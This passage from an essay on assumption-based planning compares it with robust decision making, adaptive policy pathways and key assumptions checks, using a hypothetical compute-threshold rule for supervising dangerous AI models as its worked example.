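Research on military staffs comes closest to an experimental test of the ideas behind ABP. *Supporting the Assessment of Assumptions in Command and Control*, a paper by Rydmark from the Swedish Defence University, describes a 2011 study by Brehmer and Thunholm in which staffs did not replan in time after receiving information that the assumptions behind their plans no longer held. An earlier study by Riese and colleagues had similar results. Brehmer and Thunholm also found indications that staffs can replan in time if they use techniques for identifying crucial assumptions and the early signs of their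 failure. This is encouraging for the first three steps of ABP, though Rydmark calls the results limited and uncertain.

The failures suggest that a government could choose excellent signposts for the compute-threshold rule, see them appear, and still leave the rule unchanged. It would help to name an official in advance who must formally reopen the rule within, say, 30 days of each signpost appearing.

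Rydmark concludes that command and control, the work of directing forces during an operation, has no systematically tested technique for assessing assumptions. ABP as Dewar describes it would not suit that work very well, because it starts from a finished plan and benefits from outsiders. Rydmark wants a technique that staffs can use quickly, without outside experts and before they have a finished plan. AI legislation moves slowly enough for ABP, but an agency with two days to respond to a dangerous model is in much the same position as a military staff.

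In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, Iley and Bil look for a way to manage assumptions about equipment that stays in service for decades. They compare ABP with other planning methods, ordinary risk management and the analysis engineers use to find ways a system could fail. They credit ABP with a strong structure for identifying and assessing assumptions, but find that it has no explicit step for working out why an assumption might fail and no continuous review after the planning ends.

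The first criticism is too harsh, because ABP includes naming the events that could break each assumption. The second is fairer, because although signposts are a form of monitoring and Dewar recommends returning to the assumptions of plans that are succeeding, none of the five steps requires planners to return to them. The government could add its review every few months as a formal sixth step.

Nobody seems to have run the comparison that Dewar and colleagues described in 1993. AI would be a good subject for it because technical premises can fail within months. A researcher could give 20 teams the same new AI scenario and ask half to use ABP and half to use any method they liked. After 18 months, independent judges would check which premises had failed and how many of those each team had listed. This would test only whether ABP finds the right assumptions, which the anecdotes cannot establish.

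### Running the plan through many futures

*Robust decision making* (RDM) is partly descended from ABP. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as combining ABP, decision analysis, scenarios and exploratory modelling. Analysts build a computer model of the plan and its surroundings. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, they then run the model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and use statistics to find the conditions that separate futures in which the plan does well from those in which it does badly.

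A miniature version for the compute-threshold rule needs only three uncertain quantities: the compute that a dangerous model would take today, the yearly fall in that figure, and whether distillation reduces it by a further factor of five. The rule works in December 2030 if a dangerous model still takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With three starting points, three rates and two possibilities for distillation, there are 18 futures:

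| Yearly fall in compute needed | Distillation | 10²⁷ FLOP today | 10²⁸ FLOP today | 10²⁹ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | No | Works | Works | Works |
| 1.5-fold | Fivefold saving | Fails | Works | Works |
| 2.5-fold | No | Fails | Works | Works |
| 2.5-fold | Fivefold saving | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 10-fold | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 10-fold | Fivefold saving | Fails | Fails | Fails |

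The rule works in eight of the 18 futures, but the futures aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean it has a 44 percent chance of success. It is more useful to know that the rule fails, wherever it starts, if compute needs fall tenfold a year. The government should therefore find out more about that rate before it debates anything else.

The table also shows a joint failure that a planner could miss by considering one assumption at a time. For a dangerous model that needs 10²⁸ FLOP today, the rule survives if compute needs fall 2.5-fold a year without distillation, or 1.5-fold a year with it, but it fails if they fall 2.5-fold a year with distillation. Scenario Plus criticizes ABP in general for considering assumptions singly, pointing out that a serious accident in a complex safety-critical system now takes five or more causes.

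Analysts can test an alternative policy against the same futures. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would work in 11 of the 18, which is a modest gain given that the rule would cover many more models. It would still fail in all six futures with tenfold progress.

RDM is preferable when planners can express the important premises as numbers, have several policies to compare and can afford the analysts. It suits cost and compute premises better than paradigm premises. The model above measures compute in FLOP, so it cannot produce a future in which new hardware makes FLOP the wrong measure. Planners can use ABP first to decide which quantities belong in the model.

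### Planning the switches in advance

Dutch researchers developed *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for managing water under an uncertain climate. The method starts from the idea that every policy eventually stops working. Planners estimate the conditions under which each policy would fail and map the routes from one policy to the next. For instance, a town might raise its dykes first and keep land free so it can give the river more room later.

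For the compute-threshold rule, the government could plan three policies in a row: supervise models above 10²⁶ FLOP, then those above 10²⁵, and finally any model that can attack a simulated power grid. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP today and that nobody distils one:

| Policy | Stops working if compute needs fall 2.5-fold a year | Stops working if they fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
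| Supervise models above 10²⁶ FLOP | December 2031 | December 2028 |
| Supervise models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Mid-2034 | December 2029 |
| Supervise models that pass a grid test | Doesn't depend on training compute | Doesn't depend on training compute |

At the slower rate, the government needs no switch before the rule expires in 2030. At the faster rate, it needs both switches, and lowering the threshold gains only one year. If the grid tests take three years to set up, work has to begin now for them to be ready in December 2029.

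ABP would produce many of the same actions, as hedges against particular failures, but it does not include checking whether one hedge interferes with the next. In this case, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would bring many more models under supervision, and the agency might assign its best technical staff to them just when it needed those people to develop the grid tests. A planner who draws the whole pathway is more likely to notice this conflict and hire the testers first.

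Pathways are preferable when planners know of several workable policies, change is gradual, and a switch takes long enough to need preparation. They help less if a premise can fail suddenly, for example because somebody publishes a far more efficient training method. Each switch also needs a signpost and an agency with the legal power to act on it, which the compute-threshold rule lacks.

### The intelligence analyst's quick check

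ABP takes a lot of work, especially the fifth step. Intelligence analysts use a much quicker exercise, the *key assumptions check*. The analyst writes down a judgment, lists the beliefs it depends on, and asks why each should be true and what could make it false. The check is one of several techniques known as alternative analysis. The CIA's Sherman Kent Center contrasts these with traditional analysis, which reasons from the available evidence to a forecast or an explanation. The center reported on workshops about adapting alternative analysis to give better warning of unexpected actions by non-state groups, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001.

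An analyst in mid-2024 might have judged that Chinese companies would remain a year behind American ones because of export controls on chips. In a key assumptions check, the analyst would have had to explain why fewer chips must mean weaker models. The answer was that everyone had so far needed about as much compute as the leaders, which a more efficient design would change. In an hour, the analyst could have identified the premise that DeepSeek disproved in December 2024, but the check would not have shown what to watch for or what to do.

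Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6*, a government guide to foresight exercises, describes a group version of the method. Participants rate commonly held assumptions as credible, uncertain or vulnerable in each of several scenarios, and write a more robust replacement for any that look vulnerable. RAND's eight scenarios would work well for this. For example, the assumption that non-state groups cannot afford AGI is credible in "Cold War 2" and "The Corked Bottle" but vulnerable in "The Wild Frontier". A more robust version might be that some of these groups will have AGI within three years of the leading companies.

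The ratings can vary only as much as the scenarios do. "AGI is technically possible" would be rated credible in all eight scenarios, because Pavel and colleagues assumed it in all of them.

A key assumptions check is the better choice for a journalist who has an afternoon to assess a scenario, or for officials who have no plan yet. It can also serve as a quick first pass before applying ABP in full. The check isn't enough when money or law depends on the result, because somebody then has to decide what to do about the doubtful beliefs it lists, and when. If the open question is how people would behave in a crisis, officials will learn more from a game, such as those in RAND's "Day After AGI" series, than from any of these methods.

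### Assumptions nobody can imagine

A method that works from a list of assumptions can't protect a plan against the failure of an assumption that isn't on the list. Planners can search documents, question outsiders and ask experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, but these techniques all draw on ideas that somebody already has. The worst surprises may come from premises that no one would think to write down. A long, careful list might even make matters worse if leaders come to believe that it covers everything.

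Dewar concedes the first part, writing that planners cannot hope to identify every way a plan could fail and that even the dinner for two could fall victim to a meteorite or a gang of terrorists. His aim is to reduce *avoidable* surprises, especially those from assumptions that the planners chose to make. In their 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues similarly write that planning under great uncertainty is only as good as the insight and care of the people who do it.

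Proponents can add that many disasters were imaginable beforehand. Dewar opens his book with American officers in 1940 looking for events that could lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss it out of hand. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". ABP helps with this mistake because planners must give a reason before removing an idea from the list.

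This objection has a stronger reply when the premises are technical, because a planner who words a premise in terms of results doesn't have to imagine what might break it. "Nobody can train a dangerous model with 10²⁶ FLOP or less" becomes false whether the cause is better data, a new kind of network or something no researcher has yet thought of. Signposts based on results have the same advantage. In September 2024, a planner who had never heard of reasoning models could still have seen OpenAI's scores jump and asked what had caused it.

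But the second step of ABP loses part of this advantage. Planners keep an assumption only if they can name a plausible event that would break it, so they drop any load-bearing assumption that nobody can imagine failing. They can fix this with little extra work by giving every heavily load-bearing premise a signpost based on results, even if they think the premise is safe, and reserving shaping and hedging actions for the vulnerable ones.

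They can also estimate how incomplete their list is, with a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search the same plan separately. One finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions, so it probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 assumptions, so about five are still missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because the calculation treats all assumptions as equally easy to find and the teams as independent, whereas two teams of AI researchers will tend to notice and miss the same things. The estimate also excludes any assumption that nobody could find.

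The same objection applies to the alternatives. Someone has to choose the variables in a robust decision model and the policies on a pathway, and a key assumptions check relies on an even shorter search. The best protection against an unimagined failure is probably an action that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Frelinger and Mueller aim for this with AGI Rideout. For the compute-threshold rule, it would mean giving an agency the power to change what it supervises and hiring inspectors who can examine kinds of AI that haven't been developed yet.
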